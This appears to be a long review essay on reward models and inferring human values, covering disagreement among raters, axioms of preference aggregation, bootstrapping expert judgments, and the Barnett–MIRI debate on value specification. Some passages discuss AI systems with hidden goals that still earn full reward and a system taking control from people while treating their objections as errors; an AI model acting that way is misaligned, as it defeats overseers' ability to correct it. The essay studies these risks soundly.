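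Developers can also use the low end of each range as a cautious score. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a model using the cautious score. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A distribution shows that judgments conflict, which a single score hides. It doesn't show whether the raters are split into two camps or are all unsure, and it can't show how strongly they feel, because their clicks don't record that.

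Another approach is to supply the missing context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that human raters often agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and they attribute much of the disagreement to vague questions. The best answer to "Why is the sky blue?" depends on whether a physicist or a five-year-old is asking. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better reply changes with the stated context. A reward model picked the better reply 51% of the time without the context, about the same as guessing, and 87% of the time with it. A version trained on such examples reached 98.5%. The examples were deliberately clear-cut, so real disagreements would be harder to judge.

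A stated context restores one kind of reason behind a rating, the standard the rater was applying. But someone has to state the context, or the system has to infer it. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error is at most the error in scoring replies given the right context plus the error from inferring the wrong context. Even people who agree on every detail of the context can differ about what matters.

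Developers could then fit separate models to different people. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user, which could help score many other comparisons. In the 51/49 example, personal models would give everyone their favourite reply, for an average value of 1. That works for shopping advice, but not for deciding which patient gets a kidney, because only one decision is possible and separate models would just reproduce the disagreement. A personal model also learns what someone chooses but not why, and it has far less data to learn from.

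### When no score fits

Sometimes no set of scores can match the pooled judgments. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three replies. Two-thirds of the judgments favour the first over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. To match each majority, the preferred reply must score log 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other, so the three gaps should add up to about 2.08. But the differences between three scores, taken in a circle, always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, as if everyone had found them equally good.

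A better reward model doesn't necessarily help. If the model couldn't distinguish the first reply from the third, it would miss a real difference between them, but the circle would not arise. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the loss splits exactly into loss from ignoring differences and loss from conflicts that no score can fit. As the model distinguishes more replies, the first part tends to shrink and the second to grow. On three real datasets, including preferences about jokes and sushi, a moderate level of detail often gave the best fit. Nash learning handles circles better because it doesn't need a consistent ranking.

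*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a score can contradict a unanimous judgment. If the score must be a weighted sum of an output's features, the best fit can rank B above A even though every voter prefers A. The same weights apply to every pair, so larger differences in other pairs can outweigh a small difference on which everyone agrees. A score that could take any form would respect unanimity, but it would give no guidance about outputs that nobody has compared.

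Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure can persist with more flexible scores, including small neural networks. They treat principles such as helpfulness and non-toxicity as the voters, so a reply could score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. In an idealised setting, they restore unanimity for weighted sums by spreading the comparisons evenly over all kinds of difference between outputs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a fitting algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry method. These proofs don't show how often large reward models make this mistake.

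### Reasons and refusals to compare

All of these repairs start from people's choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that those choices already leave out too much. They call preference a *thin* concept because it only ranks one option against another. Concepts like honesty, health and beauty are *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. People construct their preferences from such values, so a model trained only on those preferences is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse. For example, two raters might choose the same reply, one because it admits uncertainty and the other because it is short. They would then disagree about a long reply that admits uncertainty, but no one could predict that from their earlier choices.

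Reward models are language models, so they start with a good representation of how people use words like "honest". The one that Revel and colleagues studied also learned from choices alone to favour harmless text. But a reward model still has to infer which value was behind each choice. When someone picks a short, honest reply over a long, dishonest one, the choice is consistent with a preference for either brevity or honesty.

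Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that people have no common scale on which to weigh them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. Philosophers often test for this by improving one option slightly, say by adding a small pay rise to the job abroad. If the options had been equally good, the rise would make moving better, but many people would still find neither option better. No set of scores can represent this attitude, because staying would need the same score as moving with the rise and moving without it, yet moving with the rise is clearly better than moving without it.

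Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then decides. A reward model built this way could give several scores per output, or a range, and leave some pairs unranked. This would preserve people's refusals to compare options and some of their reasons. An assistant would still have to reply when neither option ranked higher, but if it recognised the deadlock, it could set out both options and leave the choice to the user. It would have no reason to do this if it saw only two nearly equal scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that single scores are useful because they are compact, and would keep them for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off.

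*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers to find out what alignment researchers mean by "values". The review began with 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential ones, including the InstructGPT paper, and kept those that treated values as a central concern. Two annotators then answered a list of questions about each. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined "values" nor described what the term meant, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

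The method inflates some of these figures. All four starting papers are about learning from human preferences, so the papers citing them are likely to use preferences too. The sample also stops in 2024, and Smart and colleagues don't claim that it is representative. Their annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper based values on preferences or principles, but only 54% on whether it recognised one basic value or several, and 53% on whether its account of values was thin or thick. The finding that 66% of the papers had a thin account therefore deserves little weight. The finding that most papers never said what values are is better supported, with 75% agreement.

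### Outcomes or decisions

Even a clear choice is hard to interpret without an assumption about what the person was comparing. This matters most when raters compare sequences of actions, such as two short clips of a car driving. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards received during the clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this assumption seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, so the partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash.

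Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

where V is the best total reward still achievable from that point. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which is four moves away. V(start) is then 46. One clip shows two moves that collect a coin but leave the vehicle six moves from the goal, for a partial return of −1 and a regret of 46 − (−1 + 44) = 3. The other shows two moves straight towards the goal, for a partial return of −2 and a regret of 0. Partial return favours the coin, and regret favours the direct route.

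In a similar game, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did and led to better learned behaviour. Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited choices based on regret always identify a reward function that has the same best behaviour as the true one, while choices based on partial return sometimes don't. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in a field they don't know well.

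The same group later tried to make raters' choices fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game and then asked them to compare clips. In groups of about 40, showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their choices towards the quantity shown. Teaching people to calculate one of the quantities also worked, in groups of ten. The training in partial return carried over to a different game, but the training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired participants out.

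Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the change wasn't statistically significant. A closer fit usually produced a better reward function. The clear exception was the group trained in partial return, who followed it more closely but whose choices produced a worse reward function. The researchers also discarded every "can't tell" answer before fitting, which removed refusals to compare from the data.

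The distinction hardly matters for most current training of language models, because each reply counts as a single step and the two assumptions lead to the same method. It would matter for judging an agent's work over many steps, because a rater could be approving of either a lucky result or a sound decision.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. In the game, they could compare the learned rewards with the true ones because they had set the true ones themselves. Nobody has a similar record of a person's own values, so if training raters to fit a formula also changed their values, developers might never find out.

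## Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

Because considered judgments are expensive to collect, a reward model would have to learn mostly from quick ones. That could work if quick judgments contained enough information to predict what people would conclude after reflection. The best evidence that a model can improve on the judgments it learns from is more than fifty years old.

### Formulas that beat the judge

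In *judgmental bootstrapping* (unrelated to statistical bootstrapping), a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's judgments and then uses it in place of the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. Of the formulas, 86% were more accurate than the psychologists they copied.

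A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently on another day, but the formula always gives the same rating. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows how much this matters:

judge's accuracy = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Here R_e is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores. R_s is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, and G is the correlation between that formula and the best possible weighted sum. C measures any insight that a weighted sum can't capture. The formula's accuracy is G × R_e.

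On average, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The formula therefore scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency reduces that to 77% of its value, about 0.24, and insight adds roughly 0.05. A formula that copies the psychologist loses the insight but gains slightly more by removing the inconsistency.

The result has held up well. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 259 task settings and found an average accuracy of 0.64 for the formulas and 0.55 for the people, although they calculated the 0.64 from the equation and did not test the formulas on fresh cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at realistic tasks, such as predicting bankruptcies or rainfall. The formulas did better in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07.

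In the kidney experiments, people often changed their answers when the decision was close. A reward model fitted to all their answers averages out these changes. If reflection mostly made people more consistent, such a model could be closer to their considered judgment than any one of their quick answers.

But the formulas may not have captured much of the experts' judgment. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes compared these formulas with others whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random, keeping only the direction of each weight (better past grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour). The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

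| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

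Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better every time. Yu and Kuncel (2020) found a similar result in three hiring datasets, where consistently applied random weights predicted managers' job performance better than experts did.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what information to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the features the same doctors had noted did. In all of these studies, people had already picked out the relevant features before anyone fitted a formula, whereas a reward model has to find them itself from raw text.

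Bootstrapping also depends on conditions that are less common when people judge values. Every patient in Goldberg's study had scores on the same 11 measures, and a given score meant the same thing for each patient. Goldberg also had a diagnosis to check judgments against. Without one, he would have known that a formula and a psychologist disagreed but not which was right. Kaufmann and Wittmann found only four tasks in which the criterion was somebody's opinion, such as another doctor's verdict. The average gain from bootstrapping in those tasks was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so it could easily have been a loss. For a reward model, the criterion would be the rater's own considered judgment, which someone would have to collect.

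Even under good conditions, the method removes only random error. Suppose that

quick rating = considered judgment + shared bias + random error

Averaging over many ratings shrinks the random error towards zero but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If most raters believe the false claim about the 8K screen, more ratings only increase the reward model's confidence in it. Goldberg quotes a similar warning that a model of the judges will copy any misconceptions they share.

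He also found that averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the accuracy to 0.35, and that a formula fitted to that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise. A reward model fitted to thousands of raters also averages their judgments, so to get closer to considered judgment than averaging does, it would have to correct the bias.

### Fast and slow answers to the same question

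*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) seems to report the first direct test of whether quick judgments help predict slow ones. Volunteers recruited online did two tasks. In the Fermi task, they estimated the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to give a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and another 180 to settle on a slow one. In the Politifact task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists. They could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

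The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 claims. An algorithm had to predict particular people's slow judgments, which the researchers had held back. To imitate a developer who can collect few slow judgments, they also hid most of those in the training data. In the most severe version, they left slow judgments for only about 3% of the training answers.

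The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers in training | Fermi, about 3% | Politifact, all slow answers in training | Politifact, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matching people with similar answers (best version) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
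| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| The true answer, with people's typical confidence | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The best algorithm's error was 29% lower than that of always predicting 50% on Fermi questions, but only 10% lower on political claims. With 97% of the slow judgments hidden, the best algorithms kept about two-thirds of that improvement. This is the study's most encouraging result because it suggests that a small number of slow judgments can provide much of the benefit of a larger number when there are plenty of fast ones.

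Predicting the true answer with full confidence did far worse than always predicting 50%, because the task was to predict what people would conclude, and after a few minutes many of them were still unsure or wrong. If a claim is true and someone gives it 60%, a prediction of 100% has an error of 0.16, while a prediction of 50% has an error of only 0.01. The fully confident prediction is closer only when the person puts more than 75% on the right answer. When Evans and colleagues combined the true answers with the average confidence people showed, the error fell to about 0.11.

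The same problem could affect a much more capable predictor. A language model that can produce the right answer may predict that answer even when the person would still have got it wrong after reflection. Such a prediction might be closer to idealised judgment, which is perhaps what developers want, but it would not be a correct prediction of the person's considered judgment.

Evans and colleagues say that their dataset has "serious limitations". Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally skilled, so there was little for an algorithm to learn about individuals. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms learned almost nothing from the questions' wording. The best algorithm didn't use the wording and relied on other people's answers to the same question,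 so it can't help with questions that nobody has answered yet.

Two further problems matter for reward models. First, the table has no row for predicting that people will stick with their own fast answer. A developer who already has quick ratings needs that comparison to see how much a model adds to them. Second, both tasks concern facts, and "slow" meant a few minutes alone with a question. The researchers started a third task that was closer to a value judgment, asking scientists how useful a paper was for their own research, but didn't get enough data.

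Language models have largely removed the problem with wording. They can read a question, estimate the weight of a whale, and check a politician's claim against the record, so they should at least be able to match the last row of the table. On Politifact, that would be a clear improvement on the best algorithm of 2018. But that row depends on the questions having true answers. To judge whether a person would, on reflection, have preferred a comforting reply or a blunt one, the model has to predict how that person's view would change.

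A reward model could learn to predict considered judgments from people who have rated the same replies both quickly and after reflection. Suppose that reflection lowers ratings of flattering replies by half a point on average, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 (both figures are invented). A developer would need only 100 pairs of ratings to estimate the average change with a standard error of 0.1. If the change differs between topics, however, each topic needs its own 100 pairs for the same precision, and if nobody has reflected on a topic, the model has to extrapolate from other topics.

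### Carrying a preference over to new cases

To apply a preference to new cases, a model has to identify which feature of the old ones mattered. In an example from *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of these doctors happen to specialise in family medicine. An AI health assistant could learn either that the patient values a good explanation or that the patient likes family doctors.

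Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences and then breaks them. In one set of examples, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools for analysing legal contracts. The user always prefers the tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over the tool that corrects its past errors and always works in the same way. The researchers count avoiding harm and correcting errors as deep values, and being adaptive or fixed as shallow preferences. They then swap the shallow features and ask a language model to predict whether the user will choose a fixed tool that avoids harm or an adaptive tool that corrects errors. If the model predicts the fixed tool, it has followed the deep value.

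Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, on 12,000 questions each. The models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time on average, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was about the same with 5, 20 or 40 examples, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Explicitly instructing them to follow the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

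The models seem to have had trouble inferring the value behind the choices. They matched options to values accurately when the researchers told them which values the options represented. In a similar task, people correctly predicted 91% of choices once they knew which value the user preferred. That task was easier than the one the models failed, and the main results include no human score on the harder one.

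In the examples, the value and the shallow feature always occur together, so the user's choices support both explanations equally well, and we can't conclude that the models were wrong 70% of the time. This user may care most about having a tool that adapts. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The format also exaggerates small leanings, because the models could answer only "Option A" or "Option B". A model that was 55% sure that the user cared about the shallow feature, and always gave the answer it thought more likely, would score zero. The benchmark shows which way the models lean when the examples support both explanations, but it doesn't measure how strongly.

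The experiment also tests what language models infer from a few examples in a prompt, whereas a reward model learns from many comparisons in training. All nine models are now old, so the 30% figure may not apply to current ones. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on the model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that when two features always occur together in the training data, no reward model can separate their effects, and when they nearly always do, separating them takes a lot of data. For example, if questions about work nearly always get formal replies, the ratings won't show whether people at work want formality.

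Developers can fix this problem by collecting comparisons that break the link, such as informal replies to questions about work. They need to be just as careful with considered judgments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that users who write their own prompts also determine what they rate. For example, medical experts ask about obscure topics, get replies full of jargon, and like them. Similarly, if only conscientious users gave a second, slower rating, a reward model could learn their tastes as if they were the effect of reflection. Assigning people at random to rate quickly or slowly would avoid this.

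### Values or errors

Suppose that developers had collected every comparison they could want, with no coincidences left. They could then predict all of a person's quick choices but might still not know what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in a simple mathematical setting. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

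p(R) = π

The observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation and wants to work backwards to R.

A small example shows why this fails. A rater compares three kinds of reply: accurate and plain, inaccurate and plain, and inaccurate and flattering. The rater always prefers the flattering reply to either plain one, and the accurate plain reply to the inaccurate plain one. At least three descriptions of the rater fit these choices.

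| | Value of accurate, plain | Value of inaccurate, plain | Value of inaccurate, flattering | How the rater chooses | Best reply by these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lover of truth, weak for flattery | 1 | 0 | 0 | Picks the more valuable reply, but falls for flattery whenever it appears | Accurate, plain |
| Lover of flattery | 1 | 0 | 2 | Always picks the more valuable reply | Inaccurate, flattering |
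| Perverse chooser | −1 | 0 | −2 | Always picks the less valuable reply | Inaccurate, plain |

All three descriptions predict the same choices, so further comparisons of this kind can't distinguish them. But an AI system would give a different reply depending on which description it followed.

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, we can define a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour. Observing behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever an AI system does to try to serve the person, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under at least one reward function that fits the behaviour.

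Armstrong and Mindermann's surprising result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists do, doesn't rule out contrived explanations such as a planner built to ignore its input. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any description of values and errors that fits the behaviour can be run to produce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The following three descriptions need only that program and a few extra lines.

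- The person values nothing and acts by rote.
- The person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

These descriptions are therefore about as simple as any can be. A few extra lines also turn any sensible description into its opposite, by reversing both the person's values and the way they pursue them. Someone who loves truth, for example, is then described as hating truth and being bad at avoiding it. Because the two descriptions differ by only a few lines, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

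Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with several supporting arguments, that a sensible description would be considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the same number has less effect on what they pay for wine. The theorem's proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible description is very short. Nobody trains reward models by searching for the shortest program, so the theorem doesn't imply that a real reward model will end up with one of the absurd descriptions.

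Reward models avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. The Bradley–Terry model treats people as choosing the more valuable option with some random error. Under that assumption, anyone who reliably picks flattery must value it. The model cannot represent a mistake that people make consistently, so it fails in the same way as bootstrapping does with a shared bias.

How much the theorem matters depends on what the reward model is for. If it only has to predict considered judgments, developers can collect some and check its predictions against them. A few slow ratings would help to distinguish the lover of truth from the lover of flattery, because the first would probably reject the flattering reply after thinking about it and the second would still want it. But treating the slow choice as the person's real value would still require an assumption, because reflection can go wrong too.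 For example, a person might reject flattery only because they are embarrassed to admit liking it. Nobody can collect idealised judgments, so predicting them requires a theory of which errors further reflection would remove.

### What psychology can add

People seem to infer each other's values without solving the mathematical problem. They see a friend send an angry message late at night and conclude that the friend was tired, and they often agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few simple assumptions like these, combined with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

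A language model could help predict considered judgments from quick ones because its training data contain many accounts of people who were tired, misled or showing off, and of what they said about it afterwards. The model could learn that many people enjoy flattery at the time and resent it later, which makes the lover of truth a more plausible description than the perverse chooser. Matthew Barnett's argument that language models already supply a human value function relies on this kind of knowledge.

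Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is behaving as if his is stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be relying on his confidence. Her action is the same in both cases, although her values are opposite. An observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's behaviour could tell which values she had, provided they interpreted her thoughts correctly. Developers can get some of this evidence by asking raters for their reasons, as in the kidney interviews.

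With these additions, the reward model depends on a trustworthy theory of human error. Hardly anyone would defend a choice that came from misreading a specification sheet, but other errors are disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. If a patient prefers a comforting answer about their illness to an accurate one, the theory has to classify that preference as a bias or a value, and knowing more psychology won't necessarily settle which it is.

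A mistaken theory could also be hard to correct, because a system that has concluded that a person's choices are errors can count their objections as further errors. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system serving the inferred values of an irrational person would have a reason to take control away from them. The best safeguard is probably to test the theory on considered judgments it didn't help produce, from people who have had time to think and to hear the other side. Those judgments would have to cover the disputed cases in particular, because agreement on specification sheets is weak evidence that the theory is right about comfort. This test isn't available for subjects that people can't yet think through adequately, even with help from AI (an approach known as amplification), so developers would have to trust the theory itself on those subjects.

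## The claim that language models already supply a human value function

Perhaps developers could simply ask a language model which outcomes are good, without needing a theory of human error. Matthew Barnett made this case in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI.

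Yudkowsky had argued for years that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures them. In one of his essays, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out. To repair the wish, they would have to add that she should survive, that she should not be badly burned, and so on through everything else they care about. He accepted that this list is finite, because a finite brain makes all the judgments, but he thought it was long.

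### Barnett's argument

1. MIRI's researchers saw two separate problems. One was to specify a function whose judgments about outcomes match those of ordinary people. The other was to get an AI to pursue what the function favours.
2. They expected the specification problem to be hard, mainly because human values are complex. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
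3. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an ordinary person, and it generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say.
4. It does so legibly. Anyone can ask it about an outcome and read the answer, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.
5. Developers will therefore soon be able to question a successor to GPT-4 and use its answers as an adequate value function, where "adequate" means about as good as a human.
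6. So the specification problem was easier than MIRI had suggested, and its researchers should be more optimistic than they were.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Nor did he claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand them, and he put a note at the top of the post asking readers not to interpret him that way. He also thought the specification problem was not yet completely solved.

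In the discussion that followed, someone asked whether the plan was to have a language model judge outcomes and to train an agent on its verdicts. Barnett said it basically was, assuming a good deal of engineering and a way to get the agent to pursue the goal. He thought this general strategy was more likely than not to work to his satisfaction. The language model in this plan is a reward model, though it learned about values mostly from text rather than from raters' choices.

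### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was making it want those things. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't fix what stops it from working. In his view, complexity still matters because a complicated goal is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one. In May 2024 he added a note making the same point to the essay about the genie.

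Bensinger expected training to make an AI's beliefs accurate without necessarily giving it the right preferences, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably make mistakes in other subjects too, so almost any training that rewards accuracy helps correct this. But an AI can care less about people without making worse predictions. A commenter objected that developers can make training bite back against bad behaviour too, by rewarding good behaviour in as many examples as they like. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI trained to produce diamonds. If it actually wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamonds will help it do so, it will get as much reward as an AI that wants diamonds.

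Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds that current models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in training, although he grants that they could understand these concepts without being motivated by them. Learning the concepts early matters because developers can then refer to them while a system is still weak enough to correct.

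This concerns the AI being trained more than the reward model that scores it. A reward model doesn't need to care about anything as long as it gives the right scores. Its preferences would become a problem only if it had aims of its own and adjusted its scores to serve them.

Bensinger also asked what a language model adds, given that an AI could already ask a person. Barnett thought that having the function in a computer was much more valuable. He is clearly right about reward models, because people are too slow and expensive to score every output.

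In another exchange, about complexity, one commenter summarised Barnett's point as the discovery of a very short description of human values, "call GPT and ask it what's good", and Barnett accepted the summary. Another commenter pointed out that the right goal's simplicity matters relative to that of the wrong ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI's existing concepts let it represent "what people value" in 20 bits and "what people give a thumbs-up" in 15, and that training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit. Training is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to produce the thumbs-up goal. If a more capable AI needs only 10 bits and 5 bits, both goals are easier to learn, but the odds are still 32 to 1 in favour of the thumbs-up goal.

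Soares's objection bears more directly on reward models. He wrote that the hard part of value specification was always mainly to find concepts that are still good when a powerful system pursues them as far as it can, rather than to know that you should call 911 when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He thought that people's answers to ethical dilemmas contain little of what this requires. Barnett replied that GPT-4's grasp of morality goes much deeper than emergency calls, and that if ordinary people can find such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. But Soares didn't think that ordinary people can, at least not directly. Careful people might do it indirectly, by describing a process for working out what is good.

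### Two meanings of "human values"

A commenter who had read the whole exchange thought the participants used "human values" in two ways. Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations. MIRI meant what people would conclude after much more thought, along the lines of Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". The commenter thought GPT-4 could supply values in Barnett's sense but not in MIRI's, because working those out would take new moral ideas and be about as hard as making original scientific discoveries. Language models have become much better at research since 2023, so that comparison now counts less against them. The commenter also doubted that MIRI's meaning was coherent.

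The distinction explains much of the disagreement over whether GPT-4 was "adequate". Barnett could be right that it nearly matched an ordinary person even if Soares was also right that an ordinary person's answers are not what a superintelligence should maximise. Barnett agreed that a fully autonomous superintelligence would need values in MIRI's sense, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended building AI for limited tasks first, and that MIRI had described specifying even those tasks as hard. The distinction doesn't explain the argument about caring, because an AI could know exactly what people would conclude after any amount of reflection and still not want to act on it.

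Considered judgment falls between ordinary opinion and ideal reflection. Researchers could collect it by giving 100 people a week to think about a case, then check whether a language model had predicted their conclusions. This would test Barnett's claim at a higher standard than ordinary opinion without requiring anyone to define ideal reflection.

Barnett wanted a test, and offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI systems would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. He also asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection or value specification that people can do but models would be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He expected the model would not come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition.

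This prediction is concrete, but it doesn't match the claim in dispute. Hardly anyone has invented an idea of that kind, so a model could fail the test and still judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person. Soares said it tests the relevant ability only tangentially. He added that such ideas contain very little of what is worth optimising for, so a model that passed wouldn't necessarily be a good value function.

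### How current models handle moral questions

Tests of newer models mostly support Barnett on recognising what matters in a moral question. The models' verdicts are much less stable.

For *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how an AI model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. Another AI model checked which criteria the reasoning met. On average, the 14 models tested met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other (the paper's text gives slightly lower averages than its results table, which is used here). Their overall scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, coding or Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences.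 With so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but it shows no sign that the models users like best are also the best at moral reasoning.

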